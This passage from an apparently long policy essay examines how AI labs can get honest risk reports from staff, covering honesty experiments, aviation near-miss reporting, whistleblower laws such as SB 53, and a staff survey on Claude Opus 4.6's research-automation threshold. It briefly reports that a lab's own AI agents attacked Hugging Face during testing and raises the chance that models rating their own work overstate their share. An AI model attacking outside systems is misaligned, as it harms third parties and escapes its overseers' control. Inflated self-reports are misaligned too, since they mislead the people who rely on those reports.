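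Other evidence suggests that controls and incentives don't have to damage honesty. In *The Effect of Risk Management Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Abdel-Rahim, 2016), some owners could pay for a system that made high project costs less likely. Managers were more honest when the system was in place, and even more so when the owner had chosen to buy it, although in theory the system should have hurt owners because cheaper projects leave managers more slack to take. The managers' questionnaire answers suggested that they saw the purchase as a sign of trust and wanted to reward it.

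The result suggests that people respond to what they think a measure implies about them. A lab's staff might respond better to improved testing tools than to a new penalty, even if both cost the same. The result doesn't prove that staff would welcome surveillance, because the system made projects less risky and did not monitor the managers.

How employees view their pay matters too. Drake argues in *The Effect of Personality Traits and Fairness on Honesty in Managerial Reporting* that few employees are likely to be consistently honest or consistently selfish, and that a company may be able to influence most of the others by convincing them that their pay is fair. An engineer who feels cheated over her last bonus may not care much about being candid with the people who set it.

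### Larger sums and convenient silences

The obvious objection is that $50 is tiny compared with what staff at a frontier lab can lose. The engineer in the earlier example had a $100,000 bonus at stake, and her company shares may be worth far more.

Abeler and colleagues estimated the effect of larger prizes in two ways. Comparisons within studies suggested that each extra dollar raised the score by 0.003. If that trend stayed linear, everyone would lie as much as possible once the prize had grown by about $250. Comparisons between studies suggested that each extra dollar lowered the score by 0.005, so people would become more honest as prizes grew. Neither estimate is useful for predicting how people would behave with six-figure sums at stake.

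Shares can also be a reason to speak up. Suppose the engineer holds $2 million in shares. Reporting a hazard would cause a delay that cuts their value by 1%, or $20,000, while a scandal over hiding it would cut their value by 20%, or $400,000. She is better off reporting the hazard if silence carries more than a 5% chance of a scandal. She no longer has this reason to report if she can sell her shares before anyone finds out.

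A lie about a model's capabilities could also do much more harm than a lie in a die-rolling experiment. Brunner and Ostermaier cite research showing that people consider the consequences of a lie before telling it. Someone who would cheat a researcher out of a few dollars might still refuse to hide a model's ability to help make a weapon. Experiments with small prizes can't show which of these differences matters more, and nobody could ethically run an experiment with a real hazard.

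Participants in these experiments had to report something, so they could hide the truth only by lying. An evaluator can also leave things out, and someone who would never falsely write that a model cannot do a task may feel comfortable omitting that it nearly did.

A lab could make it harder to keep quiet about a result by asking every evaluator to sign a specific statement, for instance that she knows of no result, including from unfinished or discarded runs, that points to the dangerous ability. Keeping quiet would then require a lie, which the experiments suggest many people would rather not tell. The wording matters a great deal, because NASA's engineers could have truthfully signed a statement that no turbine blade had failed, even though there were cracks.

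### Reporting without blame

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. Pilots had a reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

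The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the person who sent it. They then remove her name and return the part of the form that identifies her, stamped with the date. If the FAA later pursues her over the same event, she can use the stamped strip to show she reported it. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her license.

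She gets this protection only if she broke the rule unintentionally, filed the report within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that show she wasn't competent to do the job, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the name attached. Even with these limits, the system has recently received roughly 100,000 reports a year.

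This immunity is in one sense another rent, because the FAA gives up a penalty it could have imposed and the pilot benefits from telling it something it might not have known. So the aviation system doesn't show that people report their own mistakes for nothing. But the FAA gives up little. Without the reports, it would never have heard about many of these events, so it gives up fewer penalties than the number of reports suggests. It can also still punish deliberate violations, which are the ones that penalties are most likely to deter.

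Immunity would be most useful to a lab for mistakes that have already happened, such as leaving a safeguard off during a test or accidentally giving an AI agent internet access. The person who reports one has little to fear except blame. Immunity would do much less for a capability report made before a launch, because the engineer's team may still lose the launch if she reports, whereas the pilot's flight is already over. In the earlier example, an engineer with full immunity still needed $60,000 to speak up.

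Anonymity is also harder to arrange at a lab than in aviation. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, the report is hard to trace, because there are many thousands of pilots. But if only four people tested a model for a particular ability, leadership will have a good idea who complained about the test.

Fear can keep people quiet even without the threat of a formal penalty. In the 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units. Recorded error rates differed about tenfold between units and were higher on better-led teams, the opposite of what she had expected. Edmondson suspected that nurses on those teams were more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, then observed the units, and those he judged more open tended to have more recorded errors.

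Edmondson later developed the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes, ask for help or disagree without being humiliated. The hospital result came from eight units, too few to rule out other explanations, but it is a good reason not to take a count of reports at face value. A lab team that reports no problems may have none, or its members may be afraid of their manager. Ranking teams by how few incidents they report would encourage them to stop reporting.

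### What labs have promised their staff

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined. The chapter gives examples of what a healthy culture might look like:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
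- Staff can question decisions about serious risks.
- People who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to do so without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year.
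- It doesn't retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about serious risks.

Edmondson's finding supports treating frequent use of reporting channels as a good sign. The code lists these indicators only as examples, so a company can sign it without running a survey.

OpenAI has published a Raising Concerns Policy that prohibits retaliation, and its staff can use an anonymous hotline. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tells employees to use that policy if they think the company has broken the framework's rules, and promises to investigate. Anthropic's scaling policy has similar terms. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic allowed anonymous reports, promised a policy to protect staff from retaliation, and provided a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also said that it wouldn't use non-disparagement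 agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

These policies are mainly for people who think someone has broken a rule. An evaluator whose test produced an unwelcome score hasn't necessarily seen anyone break one, and she would probably feel odd calling a hotline about the score. Protection from retaliation also differs from the immunity pilots get, because it more clearly helps an engineer who reports a colleague's mistake than one who admits her own.

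Outside reviewers have mostly judged labs by what the labs publish. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 20% on risk governance, which included risk culture along with topics such as audits and board oversight. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%, which suggests that most companies could improve by adopting practices already in use.

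Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect what companies do. A company could score well while its engineers were afraid to speak, or badly because nobody had written down how openly people already talked. An anonymous survey of the kind the EU code mentions would be more direct, but the answers of a four-person evaluation team wouldn't really be anonymous. The company would have to combine them with other teams' answers, and might then miss the one team whose members were afraid to speak.

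## The case that leadership is told and does not act

Rewards, checks and protection from blame can help get the truth to leadership, but they accomplish little if leadership ignores it. Some people at AI companies say this has happened. If they are right, the companies need to change how executives respond to reports more than how engineers write them.

### What staff say they told their executives

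In late September 2026, The New York Times reported, in a story republished by DT Next, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. Two employees also said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that executives dismissed them or acted too slowly each time.

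Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company took every concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

Outside researchers described a similar reception. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, another group reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. The report sat in OpenAI's official program for such reports, and OpenAI fixed the flaw only after one of the researchers directly contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company.

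Two months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report for Axios on the debates inside both companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Researchers and employees feared executives would put profits first, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

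OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

### Reasons for not acting

The Times saw the messages, so there is little doubt that employees warned executives about monitoring and that the executives cited the schedule. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees, who didn't give their names because they weren't authorized to speak. Readers can't tell how senior they are or whether they would have known about every measure the company took. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its story disclosed.

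The Axios account covers more people but gives less detail about what each told an executive. The two dozen sources described the debates, and only some called executives out of touch. They also disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. An executive could have listened to both groups and still disappointed the second by siding with the first.

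Executives may also get more warnings than they can act on. Suppose staff at a lab send 40 warnings a year, and acting on each would delay a launch by two weeks. If two of the warnings precede serious incidents, reporters will look for those two and probably never hear about the other 38. The two warnings would show that leadership missed something, but not that it could have told them apart from the rest at the time.

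An executive may believe a warning and still decide not to act on it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing an incident that would cost the lab $50 million and other people $500 million. A delay that removed the risk would cost the lab $10 million. If the executive counts only the lab's losses, the delay saves an expected $2.5 million, so she doesn't delay. If she counted everyone's losses, it would save $27.5 million. A more candid report wouldn't change her decision unless it put the risk above 20%. Someone would have to make the lab bear more of the harm, or take the decision away from her, to change the outcome at 5%.

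OpenAI's leaders do act on some warnings. According to the same Times story, they decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that the company's own researchers had raised. Anthropic paused general releases six days after Mills's article appeared, though there is no evidence that a staff warning prompted the pause. But both companies were under intense public scrutiny by then, so these decisions are weak evidence of how they handle warnings that outsiders haven't heard about.

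Leadership's response also affects whether staff keep reporting. Suppose an engineer would pay $20,000 to prevent a hazard, and raising it costs her the equivalent of $5,000 in time and goodwill. She will speak up if she thinks the chance that leadership will act is greater than one in four. If she has seen leadership fail to act on colleagues' warnings, she may put the chance at one in ten and say nothing. Leadership would then receive fewer warnings and might conclude that the models had become safer.

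### Arranging not to hear

An executive can avoid receiving a warning if nobody runs the test that would produce it. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort the ways companies control information about risk into four kinds. The table gives a well-known tobacco case for each kind and an invented equivalent inside a lab.

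| Practice | What tobacco companies did | What a lab could do |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing what research people do, and how | From 1954, funded research on smoking through an industry committee that mostly steered away from whether cigarettes cause cancer | Give nobody the time to build a test that might delay a launch |
| Controlling who sees the findings | Sent sensitive research through lawyers so that they could claim legal privilege | Leave a worrying result out of the summary that goes to the board |
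| Shaping how far people trust the findings | Publicly disputed the evidence; a 1969 memo at Brown & Williamson called doubt "our product" | Demand much stronger proof of danger than of safety |
| Avoiding any admission of the risk | In 1994, seven chief executives told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive | Interpret a threshold so that no result ever counts as crossing it |

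A lab could do some of these things without meaning to hide anything. OpenAI's standard tests before the GPT-4o update left out sycophancy, for example, but that could have been an oversight, because a team under pressure can easily overlook a test it has never run. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such an oversight from a deliberate choice not to test.

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy that could help, including legal protection for people who report risks, limits on confidentiality, and requirements to run particular experiments. Legal protection can help an engineer who has seen a bad result that leadership wants to hide. A requirement to experiment would be more useful when leadership never allowed the test, because the engineer then has no result to report.

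### Equity and the right to warn

In 2024, staff leaving OpenAI learned that they could lose their shares in the company if they spoke freely. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in September that people who refused to sign an exit agreement "would lose all the equity" they had. The agreement effectively barred them from criticizing the company or telling anyone that they had signed it.

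*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared didn't involve breaking the law. They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that forbade criticizing them over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked the companies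 not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

These sums are far larger than the $60,000 warning payment in the earlier example. If Kokotajlo had thought he had even a 10% chance of losing his shares, his expected loss would have been $200,000. A company could try to offset that with a reward, but it would be cheaper to stop threatening the shares.

A company can still fire someone for objecting and give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell who is right, but those colleagues still have to decide whether it is safe to object to the next launch.

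### What California's law protects

The California Legislature tried to deal with some of these problems in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025. The law prohibits developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain reports, or from using a contract to prevent those reports. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

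The report must concern either a violation of the law's safety and transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. This is a foreseeable risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a model that helps create weapons of mass destruction, escapes its developer's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

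The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, so the law wouldn't protect the employees' disclosures to the Times.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

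These updates make it harder for executives to suppress a complaint, but only if it came through the anonymous channel. An ordinary email to an executive, like those the Times described, doesn't have to go to the directors. The law also doesn't require anyone to accept the employee's advice or give staff the power to halt a launch.

If the company retaliates, the employee only has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps an employee who suspects that the official reason for her dismissal is a pretext.

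The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law also protects any other employee who reports a violation of SB 53. The largest developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, so ignoring a threshold report could be a violation if the framework required a response. An engineer could then report the matter to the attorney general without estimating how many people the model might kill. The company can avoid a violation by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

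The institute found several weaknesses. Contractors have no protection, although labs often use them to attack and evaluate models. Nobody knows exactly which employees are covered. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, though the employee can also sue for damages. An employee can use the anonymous channel if she reports in good faith, but if her identity leaks, she is protected from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause, which is a stricter standard. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene.

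### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. The Public Press found that amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, limited protection to employees with safety responsibilities and raised the threshold for what they could report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned in its analysis of the bill that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions because the amendments had gone into print late the previous week.

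Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the Public Press he couldn't recall the reasons for the changes. Sunny Gandhi, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried about bad publicity and insiders revealing trade secrets. He defended the result as a balance between those worries and public safety. A critic of the bill's whistleblower protections argued in *More on SB 53* that California already had significant ones and that the new ones would have serious side effects.

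Under the law, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, because the risk only has to be foreseeable and material. The Public Press therefore overstated the problem when it described the law as generally not protecting people who report a danger before it causes harm. Most of the critical safety incidents on the law's list do involve harm that has already happened, but the list mainly determines which employees are covered.

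A stronger criticism of the law is that it sets a high bar for danger. An evaluator who thinks a model could help someone kill 30 people has found something serious, but she can't rely on the catastrophic-risk provision. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether her warning qualified. This is also an exaggeration, because the law asks only for reasonable cause, but that standard may not be very reassuring to someone deciding whether to risk her career.

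### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025. It would cover current staff, former employees and contractors, and it doesn't require a danger to involve a minimum number of casualties.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
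| How serious the danger must be | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Which outside bodies can receive the report | State attorney general or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

The federal bill also deals more directly with executives who hear a warning and do nothing. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the violations an employee could report include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. An engineer could therefore report that her manager had dismissed her warning. She would still need to reasonably believe that the response was inadequate, which could be difficult if executives had information she hadn't seen.

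The bill in Congress separately covers security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. An employee who won a retaliation case could get her job back and twice the pay she had lost, according to Legisletter's summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on November 5, and there was no sign by early December that it had become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

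A broader House draft would combine whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws governing model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. If courts read that ban broadly enough, staff in California could gain federal protection but lose some of the state rules whose violation they can now report.

### Cash awards from the state

The federal bill would protect whistleblowers without paying them, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people for information about securities fraud. If their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. In the budgeting theory, this is an informational rent, paid by the state instead of the employer. An employee can collect it even if her company wants her to keep quiet.

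There is fairly good evidence that awards for whistleblowers bring fraud to light. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, the False Claims Act often lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money it recovers. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the awards may not explain the whole gap.

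Companies worry that awards encourage people to skip internal channels. The SEC has reported that more than three-quarters of the insiders who received awards had first raised the matter inside their company, which is reassuring, although it leaves out everyone whose tip didn't earn an award. The SEC's rules also encourage internal reporting. An employee who goes to the SEC within 120 days of telling her company is treated as if she had reported on the earlier date, and using internal channels can increase her award. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the law that created the program protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, which gives a cautious employee a reason to go there first.

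The SEC's model doesn't fit capability reports very well. Awards come out of penalties, and the maximum penalty under SB 53's safety rules is $1 million per violation. Even a 30% share of that would be $300,000, about a seventh of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Congress or the states would have to set much larger penalties, or pay awards from some other fund, to outweigh a senior engineer's equity.

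A more awkward problem is that the scheme can pay engineers to delay their reports. Suppose an engineer finds a hazard before a launch. If she reports it and the lab fixes it, she gets no award because nobody has broken the law. If she waits until the lab has released the model and made misleading statements about it, she might receive $200,000. If she thinks the state has an even chance of winning the case, waiting is worth $100,000 to her on average. Few engineers would let a dangerous release go ahead for that reason, but a scheme meant to bring out early warnings shouldn't reward delay.

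A regulator could pay for hazard reports even if no one had broken the law. But it would have to decide how dangerous each hazard was, often from information that is hard to verify, and guard against people inventing hazards for the money.

Whistleblower awards suit an employee who has proof that her company lied, for example by misleading investors or giving the government false assurances to win a contract. Existing law may already reward her in those cases. It offers much less to an evaluator who thinks her executives read an accurate report and made a bad decision.

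### Protecting an informant by responding less to her

An employee who seeks protection after being punished must prove why her manager punished her. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, studied how an authority could make threats less effective beforehand. In their model, a monitor knows whether an agent is misbehaving and can tell a principal, who decides whether to intervene. The agent doesn't see the message but does see any intervention, and he can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

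If the principal intervenes after every complaint and never otherwise, the agent can infer from an intervention that the monitor complained. His threat to retaliate then keeps the monitor quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel showed that the principal has to make intervention depend less on the monitor's reports, so that the agent can't learn much from it.

In a lab, the principal might be the board, with a manager who is hiding a hazard as the agent and an engineer on his team as the monitor. Suppose the engineer would give up $30,000 to tell the board the truth, and the board reviews the team whenever she complains. The manager warns her that her career will suffer if there is a review.

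If the board also reviews some teams that nobody has complained about, the manager may carry out his threat even if the engineer stays silent, so silence protects her less. If q is the chance of a review without a complaint, complaining raises that chance to 1. A threat that would cost her T keeps her quiet only if (1 − q)T is at least $30,000. In the table, the manager's assumed cost of carrying out a threat is half of hers, perhaps because he loses some of a good engineer's work.

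| Chance of a review without a complaint | Smallest threat that keeps her quiet | Manager's average cost of keeping her quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 | $0 |
| 25% | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| 50% | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| 75% | $120,000 | $45,000 |

When the board reviews only after complaints, the manager can silence an engineer with a threat he never has to carry out. If there is a 50% chance of a review even without a complaint, he has to punish her half the time when she stays silent, or nobody will believe his next threat. If hiding the hazard is worth only $10,000 to him, he will give up. If the chance is 75%, he would have to threaten her with a loss of $120,000, which may be more than he can inflict.

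The board could also ignore some complaints, but that works badly in this example. If it reviewed half of all complaints and nothing else, the manager would again need a $60,000 threat, but he would never have to carry it out, because there would be no review if the engineer stayed silent. Extra reviews cost the board more, but they make intimidation expensive and sometimes find the hazard even when nobody has complained.

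This result doesn't excuse executives who dismiss warnings. The board in the example commits in advance to a rule that includes more reviews than the complaints call for, whereas an executive who ignores an awkward email is only doing less. The rule also wouldn't have protected the OpenAI employees who wrote directly to executives, because the people who could retaliate already knew who had complained.

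Routine board review of most high-risk launches could make SB 53's anonymous channel safer. The law keeps a disclosure from any officer the employee accuses, but other officers see it, including those who want the launch to go ahead. If the testing team is small, an officer may guess who complained once a review begins. Routine reviews would make that guess harder.

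## Do engineers know more, and which way do their reports lean?

Paying for honesty can't correct honest mistakes, and it gets expensive if mistakes are the main reason hazards go unreported.

Suppose a lab's models have 20 hazards in a year. Engineers report 12 without a reward, hide two and never notice the other six. The lab then starts paying the $60,000 from the earlier example for every hazard report. It can't tell which hazards engineers would have reported anyway, so it pays for all 14 reports to get two new ones, or $420,000 per new report. If engineers had been hiding all eight unreported hazards, each new report would have cost $150,000. The case for rents therefore depends on how much engineers know but don't report. There is much better evidence on how often they are mistaken.

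### How well developers judge their own speed

In early 2025, METR tested whether experienced programmers could tell how much AI was helping them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task.

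The developers forecast that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. After the study, they thought it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The developers had little reason to lie, since METR paid them $150 an hour whether AI helped or not and no product launch depended on the result. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. Economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the developers' time and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, although METR gave them an incentive to forecast accurately. A scoring rule can get people to report what they believe, but these experts' beliefs were wrong.

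The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved a great deal. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR warned that the data were unreliable, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated it at about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favor AI.

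The first trial had some of the same problems. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, recalls not submitting large, open-ended tasks, on which AI might have helped more. Leaving them out could have distorted the measured effect of AI, but it doesn't explain why the developers misjudged that effect on the tasks they did submit.

People now claim much bigger gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's explanation is that people use AI for extra jobs that used to take too long, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, and that many of these jobs aren't worth much.

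METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the resulting work, it was confident that the respondents had overstated their gains. It advises AI companies to ask managers or productivity researchers such questions before asking individual engineers. The people doing the work may not be the best informed about how much they gained.

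Engineers can still be reliable about what they observe directly, such as a model breaking into a test server during an evaluation. A developer estimating how much AI speeds her up has to imagine doing the same work without it. Many of the questions that matter to leadership also require imagining something unobserved, such as what a model could do with better tools or another three months of work.

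### Sixteen opinions about a junior researcher

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, which was one of its thresholds at the time. The automated tests could no longer rule this out because the model had done so well on most of them. According to the model's system card (the document a lab publishes about a new model's abilities and risks), the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

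Anthropic had surveyed staff about earlier models, including Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Those surveys concentrated on heavy users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, so this time the company included people from general research and infrastructure.

The main question was whether three months of improvements to the surrounding software would probably make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five more optimistic respondents, several of whom had given other answers that conflicted with their optimism, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic wrote that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it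 reported the final result as 0 of 16.

METR found a mistake in that count. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had treated the missing answer as a no.

It makes sense to go back to people who contradict themselves, but a company that goes back only to those with alarming answers will lower the count of such answers even if it pressures no one. Suppose ten of 20 staff think a model can replace a researcher and ten think it can't, and two people on each side tick the wrong box. The first count is ten yes and ten no. The company talks to the ten who said yes, and two of them correct themselves. Nobody talks to the two who said no by mistake, so the final count is eight yes. Under the theory of audits described earlier, the company should instead check the answers that someone eager to launch would give.

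METR saw summaries of the five conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, however, Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-up amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes.

The answer options were a bigger problem. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box and leadership would have read "0 of 16". Mowshowitz argued that even a 10% chance should have been enough to trigger the stronger safeguards. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also objected, less strongly, to the survey's framing. The form stated that staff's answers would help rule the threshold in or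 out, and the main question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

The same 16 people estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median estimate of 100%. Some of that spread must come from differences in their jobs, but an executive who asked only one or two of them could have heard almost any figure in the range.

Some respondents may also have underestimated what the model could do with better software around it. In one test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 190 times as fast using Anthropic's standard setup and 427 times as fast using an experimental one. Anthropic equated a 300-fold gain with about 40 hours of expert work. Someone who had used only the standard setup would have had trouble predicting the 427-fold result. METR was especially doubtful that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they had hardly used.

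The staff's conclusion still seems to have been right. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. More answer options would have improved the survey, but a bonus for honesty would not have, since there is no evidence that anyone lied.

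Anthropic's policy has since moved to a threshold based on the pace of AI progress, but the company still asks its staff for their impressions. METR noted that the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reported a Slack poll of 130 people. According to gentic.news, the median respondent claimed about four times the usual output. A larger sample evens out individual quirks but doesn't correct an error that most respondents share.

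### Grading the work instead of asking about it

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, a measure that doesn't depend on asking staff for their opinions. It grades AI research work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

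The company worked this out from Slack messages and other internal records. People write those to get their work done, so they have less reason to slant them than to slant survey answers. If leadership tied funding or safeguards to the index, engineers could gain a reason to describe the same work differently.

Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on the index that its own models had made the ratings. The models might give Claude too much credit, or misread a terse exchange between two people who had already talked in person. A lab could check for these errors by having people rate a random sample of the records without seeing the model's ratings, then publishing how often the human and model ratings agreed.

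In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the figures don't measure the size of the speedup. If AI made 26% of the work ten times as fast and the rest no faster, a job that used to take 100 hours would take about 77, which is only 1.3 times as fast overall.

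Leadership doesn't have a better estimate than engineers of how much AI speeds up research. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, as writing in November that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR's researchers had their own disagreements and uncertainties after studying the company's internal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sometimes staff and leadership both miss even a major event. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to establish that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

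### Making results look better

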